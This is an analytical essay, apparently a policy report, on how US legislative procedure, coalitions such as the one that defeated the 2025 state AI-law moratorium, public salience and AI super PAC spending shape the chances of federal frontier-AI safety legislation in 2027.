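The Senate leader also has to find time for the bill. A single opposing senator can force the leader to win two votes to end debate, one on taking up the bill and another on the bill itself, with up to 30 hours of further debate after each. Even if 60 senators support it, a contested AI bill could easily take up a week the leader wanted for spending bills or nominations.

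This gives senators who care about AI a reason to care who their leader is. After Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both of them, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and proposing a Select Committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, and reportedly would also empower existing committees to oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The leadership was still in dispute on 30 November, when Hickok and Rotenberg (2026)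 criticised Schumer in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023.

Whether a new committee would make an AI law more likely depends on its jurisdiction. If AI bills had to go through it, its chair would become one more person who could block them. If it could only hold hearings, it could neither block bills nor advance them. In 2007, the House created a select committee on global warming without the power to report legislation, partly because John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, guarded his own committee's territory. The climate bill that passed the House two years later went through Energy and Commerce, then died in the Senate.

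Hickenlooper wrote that his committee could "complement" the existing ones, which leaves open whether it could send bills to the floor. Creating it would require a Senate resolution, which opponents could filibuster, and a joint committee would also need the House's agreement. I suspect an AI committee would be most useful for educating senators, and that advocates in a hurry would do better to try to persuade whoever chairs the Commerce Committee.

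### Counting votes in January 2027

The new Senate will have 56 members in the Democratic caucus, including two independents, and 44 Republicans. In the House, Democrats have won 260 seats and Republicans 173, and two Louisiana seats are going to runoffs. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill needs if every Democrat supports it and every member votes.

| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
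|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Before the election, the Democratic caucus had 47 senators and needed 13 Republicans to end debate. Needing only four is a big improvement, but that number assumes a united caucus. It rises by one for each Democrat who votes no, whether they think the bill is too strict or object to it overriding state laws.

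Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten of the vetoes that presidents have returned to it. To override a veto of an AI bill, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House would need to vote against a president of their own party.

So President Trump's position probably matters more than any senator's. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. But Roll Call reported that Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Together, these reports suggest that his ideal policy is a little above current law on the line from 0 to 10.

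If that is right, the election changed less than one might expect from the seat totals. It moved the House median and the 60th senator towards stricter rules but left the president where he was. If his limit was already the lowest, the range of bills that could become law does not grow, as in the worked example. The election did change who makes the proposals. Democrats will chair every committee and control the floor of both chambers, so they can aim for the strict end of that range.

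### The courts

Judges can stop the government from using a law only after Congress has passed it. One of the FRONTIER Act's stronger provisions would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

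Sending every case to a single court prevents companies from shopping for a friendly judge, but they can still challenge the law itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment when it made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. AI developers could make a similar argument against having to publish their safety plans. Their argument might be weaker, since a company's security procedures are less a matter of opinion than its definition of hate speech, but a lawsuit could still delay the rules.

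### Riding on a bill that has to pass

Some bills are so important that Congress nearly always passes them, such as the annual defence authorisation and the laws that fund the government. An AI provision included in one of these bills doesn't need its own floor time, and a president who dislikes the provision must decide whether blocking it is worth vetoing the whole bill.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal AI research, became law this way, as part of the defence bill for 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, with 81 votes in the Senate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would borrow its definition of artificial intelligence from the Initiative Act.

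Adding an AI provision to the defence bill avoids some veto players but introduces others. The leaders of the Armed Services committees decide what goes into the final bill, and they usually want the consent of the committee that would have handled the provision as a separate bill. The defence bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only 51, but senators can object to any provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, which would exclude most safety rules.

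A rider is also easy to remove if enough members notice and dislike it. Supporters of preemption tried both kinds of bill in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Must-pass bills therefore seem best suited to modest provisions that a few powerful people want and hardly anyone opposes.

### Trading preemption for safety rules

Another way to win over a veto player is to offer him something he wants on a different subject. In 2026 this meant preemption of state AI laws, which companies and many Republicans wanted, while safety advocates wanted federal duties for frontier developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) observed that until that spring the White House had responded to AI risk mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

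The worked example shows why such a trade can succeed. The president's ideal is 2. A bill at 6 is four steps from that and current law is only two, so he would veto the bill. Suppose preemption is worth three steps to him. Adding it to the bill leaves him only one step worse off than his ideal, compared with two under current law, so he signs. The 60th senator was indifferent between a bill at 6 and current law, so valuing preemption even slightly is enough to win that senator's vote.

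The House median, though, could have had a bill just under 4 without preemption, about two steps from her ideal. She gains from the trade only if she minds losing the states' power to regulate less than she minds those two steps. If she minds it more, she should take the weaker bill, even though the bargain would still be better for her than current law.

The June draft proposed broad preemption. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed what the states would lose, such as a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because the draft would replace them with similar national duties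 that state attorneys general could still enforce. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

The draft drew opposition from several directions. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said that it turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, joined other co-chairs of a House AI commission in saying the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone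 had proposed, but still thought that preemption made it worse than nothing.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the bill. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. California's law on training data would seem to survive. The sponsors also narrowed the federal duties. The June version would have required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed outside organisation to keep assessing its safety measures. The July version limited this requirement to "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

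Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to the release on Capitol Releases. ARI called it an improvement but still objected to preemption.

The June version would have ended preemption after three years, which Trahan's office argued would force Congress to stay engaged. The expiry date would also have made gridlock favor the states, because they would have recovered their powers unless the companies could get an extension past every veto player again. The summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date. Without one, gridlock would favor the companies, because the states and their allies would need a new act of Congress to get those powers back. Narrow preemption that lasts indefinitely may hurt the states more than broad preemption that lasts three years.

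The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so extending the rules to smaller developers would also take another act of Congress.

The SAFE AI Act, outlined on 19 November, would require more on safety than the FRONTIER Act, but it had only one Republican sponsor, while three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors were Republicans. Neither bill would need Republican votes in the new House, but the sponsors' party is still evidence of whether a bill could win over the four Republicans it needs in the Senate, and the president.

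Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors of both will have to reintroduce them after 3 January 2027. House Democrats could then drop preemption and still pass a bill easily in the House. To win over four Republican senators and Trump, they would have to offer something else or settle for rules mild enough that those five would accept them with nothing in return.

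## Who joins forces for and against AI safety laws?

When legislators vote, they often consider the views of people and groups outside the legislature, such as a governor of their own party, a trade association or a radio host. An analyst can track them with a coalition map, which lists the groups for and against a proposal, along with their reasons, their resources and the issues likely to divide them.

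Meltsner's checklist already includes each group's reasons and resources. The analyst adds what would make each group leave the coalition, then compares the groups in pairs to find any two that could not support the same text.

Campaigners for children's online safety disagree about age checks. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide from September 2026, Fairplay and Encode want laws that require these checks, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology see them as an ID checkpoint on the internet. A PRINCE table with one row for "child-safety groups" would hide this disagreement. A sponsor who added age checks to win the support of these groups would lose some of them.

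### A map with six factions

Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, the nonprofit sister of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for Democrats. She updated her guide three days after the November 2026 election, in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). It divides American AI politics into six factions:

- The Tech Right, which includes venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, thinks regulation protects incumbents and helps China. It wants one federal law to override the states.
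- AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers.
- AI Ethics is concerned with harms such as bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists, mostly on the left, object to who controls AI more than to the technology.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust Big Tech.
- Pragmatists help write bills and stay out of campaigns.

The factions also differ in their political resources. Only the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists spent heavily on the 2026 elections. MAGA Populists contributed voters, and AI Ethics has influence but no campaign money.

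Democrats who like the technology industry have no obvious place on the map. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, describes a paper in which the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group, argues that the Democrats' hostility to tech companies drove away working-class voters and young men. A Democratic senator who agreed might vote with the Tech Right on preemption without sharing any of its other views.

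Unions and state officials are also hard to place in one camp. Gage's September edition points out that the building trades want jobs constructing data centres, teachers' unions fund a populist group that campaigns against AI money, and actors and screenwriters are fighting over the use of their work as training data. State officials come from both parties and several factions, but they share an interest in keeping their powers.

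Some of the dividing lines closely match what the groups have published, including the split on the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populists who fear for workers and families and want limits on minors' use of chatbots or on data centres, though it calls their proposals sometimes vague, especially on labour.

It is less clear who belongs to the Tech Right. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared what companies asked of the Trump administration in early 2025. OpenAI wanted preemption with a purely voluntary national framework. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. But TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models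 until national standards existed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the moratorium that Congress considered "far too blunt an instrument". Anthropic's political money went to the AI Safety side, and Amodei's position fits that grouping, but TechNet's does not.

The division between AI Safety and AI Ethics is old. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who call them overlapping communities, say much of the public attention to their dispute dates from March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for six months. Critics replied that the letter emphasized speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing. The two camps may also want different things from a bill. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation is as bad as none, so their allies against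 deregulation could lose their support by accepting a modest transparency bill.

Others have grouped the sides differently. In 2023 Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, and populists were not among them. *AI Discourse Analyzed* used AI to summarise the views of about 740 Twitter accounts and sorted them into five clusters, including "High P(doom)ers" and "Open Source Democratizers". That method is reasonable for studying opinion among people who post about AI, but it would have been little help in predicting what happened in 2025, when much of the pressure came from governors, attorneys general and the listeners of a right-wing podcast.

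### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2024 Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a pause on AI regulation as a "learning period". A year later House Republicans put a version of it into the budget reconciliation bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Representative Jay Obernolte had said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing," but he supported the provision.

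The House passed the whole bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote in May 2025. The vote was weak evidence of support for the moratorium because few members had discussed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. She said she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, which was a serious threat because the bill had passed by only one vote.

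In the Senate, Ted Cruz had to make the moratorium look like a budget measure. He tied it to $500 million in new broadband grants, which states could take only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. A state that took any of the money would also risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. According to Obsolete, the offer was most tempting to rural, Republican states. Montana's share of that programme equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

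Many insiders expected the Senate parliamentarian to rule the provision out. She allowed it, so opponents needed a majority to remove it from the bill. That meant all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter against the provision, and two more Republicans had expressed concerns.

Blackburn also sought a compromise, and had privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that they agreed on Sunday 29 June to a pause of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the provision. Politico reported that she also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online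 Safety Act.

The deal lasted about a day. That Sunday night, LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, published an analysis concluding that the text probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. A comma separated the list of exempt laws from the condition that a law place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, LawAI argued that the comma made the condition apply to the whole list. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, almost exclusively targets AI, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate.

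Supporters of the deal read the text differently. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the text only added a few examples to an existing exemption for generally applicable laws. But Blackburn had accepted the deal to protect particular laws, and she now had reason to think it might not protect them. On Monday night she abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her fear that Big Tech could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". After 4 a.m. on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment, with only Thom Tillis voting against it.

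The 99 votes to remove the moratorium greatly exaggerate the opposition to it. Cruz endorsed the amendment once he saw that he would lose. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, accepts the explanation of Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, that the lopsided vote was a way to save face. The outcome had depended on three or four Republicans. An analyst who treated all 99 votes as support for state AI laws would badly overestimate the chance of passing new ones.

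### What each group contributed

The moratorium threatened state officials most immediately, and many of them belonged to the party that controlled the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's Democrats. Republican governors (2025) began their letter by praising Trump's bill, then complained about "one small portion" of it. A Republican senator could therefore oppose the moratorium without seeming to oppose the president's tax cuts.

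Child-safety groups' response determined whether the compromise could provide political cover, because its exemptions were meant to answer their complaint. Their approval would have made it much easier for Blackburn to stick with it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Common Sense Media instead urged senators to reject the new language. It also objected that Cruz and Blackburn had drafted the language without its input.

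Artists supplied a law worth defending, the ELVIS Act, and a senator who had to defend it, because Nashville's music industry is in Blackburn's state. She could use the act as a concrete test for any exemption. On the Senate floor, she said that the states were the ones "protecting our entertainers", according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station.

Populist Republicans opposed the moratorium from within Trump's own movement. The podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis told listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported his claim that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Trump's neutrality mattered, whether or not Davis influenced it. His commerce secretary and AI adviser backed the moratorium, but Axios' *What the AI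 pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that Trump himself never said anything specific about it.

The safety groups brought expertise and organisation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership within a day, and credits Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation with building much of the coalition. This work required lawyers who could read an amendment on a Sunday night and people who knew where to send their analysis, but it didn't require a large membership.

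Several of these groups have claimed or received credit for the victory. Republican staff and conservative lobbyists told The Verge that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, while Transformer wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the safety groups. We can't separate their effects because everyone was lobbying her on the same Monday. The legal analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal, and the calls made it politically harder to stay, so quite possibly neither would have been enough alone.

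According to Transformer's account, Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium on everything except the laws she cared about, which did not include laws on extreme risks. The account concludes that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. That is less comfortable for the safety groups, but it seems reasonable. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone in the fight except the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioned catastrophic risk aloud. Mapping the coalitions that weekend would have shown an easy way to split the opposition, and Cruz found it. He lost because he kept a condition that made the exemptions unreliable.

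### The defence bill and the executive order

Preemption returned in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill. Much of the same coalition objected. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, along with the governors Gavin Newsom, a California Democrat, and Ron DeSantis, a Florida Republican. House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 26 November (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

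This time the opponents faced President Trump, who publicly supported adding preemption to the defence bill. A leaked draft executive order would also have had his administration sue states over their AI laws. The House letter opposed both the addition to the bill and the order. By early December the Republican leaders had given up on adding preemption to the bill, which gave the coalition its second win.

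The executive order Trump signed on 11 December set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states and directed agencies to withhold some federal funds from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. Blackburn had wanted a similar exemption in June. A child-safety group that trusted the exemption would have one less reason to oppose the next preemption bill.

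Most of the tactics the coalition had used in the summer could not work against the executive order. There was no bill to amend, and calls to senators could not stop the president from signing. The coalition had to turn to the courts, where its attorneys general have standing and lawyers but members such as podcasters can do little to help.

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. That seems too strong, because an order can threaten states with lawsuits and lost grants but cannot repeal their laws. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois still existed in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan wrote them into their draft. Sanders and Schneier's argument that the order clarified the divisions within both parties is more persuasive.

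### Can the same coalition pass a law?

Supporters of a federal safety law will need four Republican senators in 2027 if the Democratic caucus holds together, the same number that opponents of the moratorium needed in 2025. These votes will probably be harder to win, because it is easier for a senator to vote against taking power from her state than to vote for new federal duties. Paul, a libertarian, could easily vote against the moratorium but is very unlikely to vote for new federal duties. Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment, lost her seat in November 2026.

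Blocking a law takes less agreement than passing one. The members of a blocking coalition can each prefer current law for a different reason and agree on nothing else. A coalition trying to pass a law needs a single text that every member prefers to current law. As Amba Kak put it in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, it is easy to agree on "what we don't want".

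The table applies this to the 2025 coalition. The last column is an inference from the groups' positions, and any group might act unexpectedly.

| Group | Why it opposed the moratorium | What might make it leave a coalition for a federal safety law |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | It threatened their laws and powers | Broad preemption |
| Child-safety groups | It threatened laws protecting minors | Age checks, for some; no age checks, for others |
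| Artists | It threatened laws on voice and likeness | A side deal protecting those laws |
| Populist Republicans | They distrust Big Tech or defend states' rights | A powerful new federal agency, or pressure from Trump |
| Ethics groups | It gave the industry a free pass | Duties they consider too weak |
| Safety groups | It left frontier models without rules | Loss of the duties on catastrophic risk |

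Several of these conflict. Offering companies preemption would drive away state officials, and stricter duties would keep the ethics groups but lose some of the Republicans. The populist row contains two groups. A political consultant told Obsolete that some Republican opponents resented special treatment for Big Tech, while others cared about states' rights. The first group might support a tough federal law on large developers, but the second might see it as more interference from Washington.

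Blackburn's own Kids Online Safety Act shows that enough support to help block a measure may not be enough to pass one. The Senate passed the act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. A year after the Senate vote, concern about child safety helped defeat a provision that the leaders of both chambers had supported, but the act was still not law. Axios reported in July 2025 that senior House Republicans had problems with how the act treated online content.

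The coalition can still be useful to someone who wants a federal law. Because it can threaten a bad bill, its members have something to bargain with. A company that expects to lose another fight over pure preemption has more reason to accept some federal duties. But a deal that satisfies the safety groups may lead their recent allies to oppose it.

### How broad should an alliance be?

Supporters of broad alliances argue that AI safety groups are too weak on their own. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies that can lend it their power. McCoy expects the people AI already affects, such as workers who fear for their jobs, to fight hardest. McCoy also thinks that Congress will pass something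 on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape it.

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. The first objection is that the movement's demands would have to change, because the best policy depends on shifting technical facts, such as how much computation goes into training a model and how much into running it. A movement formed around a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or a pause at the level of GPT-4, would by then have been asking for something unworkable. Small expert groups can change their minds quickly, but members of a mass movement may see a change as betrayal.

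Leicht also thinks a safety movement would have trouble telling whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such public measure. People who joined because they worried about jobs or disliked billionaires would probably shift to goals with visible progress, and politicians could then satisfy them with laws that did little about catastrophic risk.

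Leicht also worries about credibility. He thinks the moratorium was defeated because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year building a populist movement, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls as the work of paid organisers. Research suggests that radical protesters can help moderates, but Leicht notes that this depends on the public seeing the two groups as clearly distinct, which is unlikely if they share funders.

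The 2025 fight only partly supports his view. Bannon's listeners do seem to have been angry on their own, and Leicht observes that the protest group PauseAI played a very small role compared with them. But organised groups also contributed a good deal. Obsolete counted more than 140 civil society organisations in a coalition assembled by the advocacy group Demand Progress. This organising did not ruin the coalition's credibility, perhaps because most of its members were plainly speaking for themselves.

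Some fear that safety will disappear in a list of other causes. Transformer's article responds with a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, which found that existential risk already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The article argues that safety groups therefore have little attention to lose, and that a coalition may be the only way to get their concern considered at all. This argument is good for public opinion but weaker for legislation, because safety groups have sometimes obtained provisions by persuading a few legislators, and a broad coalition could bargain those provisions away.

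Part of the dispute comes from treating all alliances as the same. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes politics that safety advocates cannot avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as views on immigration or the Middle East, which make them less credible to people who disagree. Members of the moratorium coalition agreed to remove one provision, without having to adopt each other's causes. Bannon did not endorse Cantwell's views on broadband, and LawAI did not have to share Bannon's opinion of tech companies. Leicht's own alternative is similar: narrow groups that each speak for a constituency, such as Encode for young people, and can cooperate case by case.

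Supporters of AI safety laws also have to decide which reasons to give in public. Mowshowitz argues that opponents of a bad bill can point to any of its faults, while supporters of a good one need to state what they actually care about. One reader drew the opposite lesson from the moratorium fight, that sponsors should build a giant coalition by filling a bill with things other groups want. That may get more votes, but it does little to protect the safety provisions when negotiators start cutting, because most of the coalition would not notice if those provisions went first.

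In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht proposes a quite different partnership, in which safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, would trade federal safety rules for broad preemption. He thinks both camps understand how important AI will be, and that populists of both parties will push them aside if they keep fighting each other. The partners might agree on a text, which is a clear advantage over the coalition of 2025. But the partnership would leave out the state officials, child-safety groups and populists who defeated preemption twice in 2025, and they would have every reason to try to defeat it again.

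## How do public attention and company interests change what can pass?

A coalition's chances also depend on how closely voters follow the issue. Legislators can ignore an opinion that most voters hold if hardly any of them will base their vote on it. Political scientists therefore distinguish support (how many people favour a proposal) from salience (how much it matters to them compared with other issues).

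Suppose that 70% of voters favour a licensing bill and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A legislator who votes for the bill risks losing the votes of 3% of the electorate, while one who votes against it risks losing only 1.4%. On these invented numbers, a legislator who cares about re-election would oppose a bill that most voters favour.

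### Concentrated costs and quiet politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why the opponents of a regulation often care more than its supporters. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The costs of frontier safety rules fall on a few developers, so they hire lobbyists. The benefit, a slightly smaller chance of a catastrophe, is spread across so many people that hardly anyone will lobby for it.

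Wilson thought organised opponents sometimes lose. Laws of this kind pass when a "policy entrepreneur" draws public attention to the problem, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and Congress passed a law in 1966, a few months after General Motors admitted having him investigated.

Data centres reverse the pattern. Nearby residents may have to put up with noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills, while the benefits are spread over AI users everywhere, so the residents are the ones who organise.

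Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared political fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters were paying attention and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Managers had less success on executive pay, which angered voters. Culpepper concluded that business influence falls as public attention rises.

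On this view, companies should have the most success in changing the details of AI bills. Between June and July 2026, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors limited its outside assessments to "very large" developers, a change few voters will hear about. Nothing in the text shows that companies asked for it, but it is the kind of change they could get by meeting with lawmakers. They would have a much harder time getting a child-safety provision removed.

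Raising public attention is not easy either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action. A campaign could therefore raise support for a policy in opinion polls while reducing the number of people who contact their legislators about it.

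### What a developer wants from a rule

Under licensing, a developer is likely to worry most about delay. If approval takes three months, the developer loses three months of sales, and a competitor that already has approval can take its customers. A duty to report incidents, by contrast, doesn't delay a release.

It is harder for companies to estimate the cost of liability, since a court may award damages years later for a harm that nobody foresaw. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the super PAC network of that name wants one federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. A single national rule also saves companies from complying with many different state laws, so some would accept federal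 duties in exchange for preemption of those laws.

Companies object to publishing their safety plans because the plans could help competitors or hackers. A sponsor can deal with much of this objection by letting companies file the sensitive parts confidentially, though outsiders then can't check them.

A rule can also help a company it burdens if it burdens smaller competitors more. A developer with $5 billion in revenue can easily afford an audit that would ruin a start-up. A venture capital firm with stakes in many start-ups has the opposite interest, which is consistent with the $50 million that the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz together gave Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

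Reputation may push a company the other way. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, and in February 2026 it announced $20 million for Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. It explained that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Rules that match what Anthropic already does would also be easier for it to support than for a competitor that has to change. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters, but it makes little difference to a vote count.

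American lobbyists must disclose what clients paid them and which issues and bills they worked on, but not which side they took. A large payment shows that a bill is salient to a company, but the analyst has to find the company's position elsewhere, for example in letters and submissions like those the companies sent to the Trump administration in early 2025.

Public statements can be vague. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, paraphrased some AI leaders' message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really". Donations are better evidence because they cost money, but they may not reflect a company's view. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First,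 Leading the Future's main rival, while OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future.

### What the money did in November 2026

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. The Tech Right spent $27.9 million and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, so about 61% came from groups that want stricter rules. Other counts are higher. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, and Citation Needed's tracker lists $37.6 million for Leading the Future alone. Late filings and different ways of classifying groups probably explain most of the gap.

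Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries, above all on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who co-wrote his state's frontier safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and safety groups spent more than that to support him. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

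After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings shortly before the vote and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Avoiding contested races can make a network look more powerful than it is. Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, a crypto network that advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

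Leading the Future's own record is harder to state because sources disagree about which races to include. Gage writes that it entered and lost three competitive general-election races: Darline Graham's in South Carolina, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. But White (2026), using federal filings in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending. The only AI money White records in her general election came from the Guardrails Alliance, a populist group that opposed her.

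That leaves two losses. Gage also credits the network with a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, and lists it separately from the safe seats, so a fair count might be one win and two losses. Two or three races are far too few to show what effect the money had.

The Democratic wave makes it harder still, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most groups that backed Republicans in close races were going to lose. Public First supported candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The populist groups beat all 11 of their targets, nearly all of them Republicans. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat they also targeted, is harder to attribute to the wave.

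An analyst would need to compare similar districts to isolate the money's effect. Suppose Republicans' margins fell by 8 points from the previous election in districts without AI money. A Republican who had won by 5 points should then lose by 3. If she has Leading the Future's support and loses by 3, the money made no visible difference. If she loses by 6, the money may have hurt her, or the network may have picked a weak candidate.

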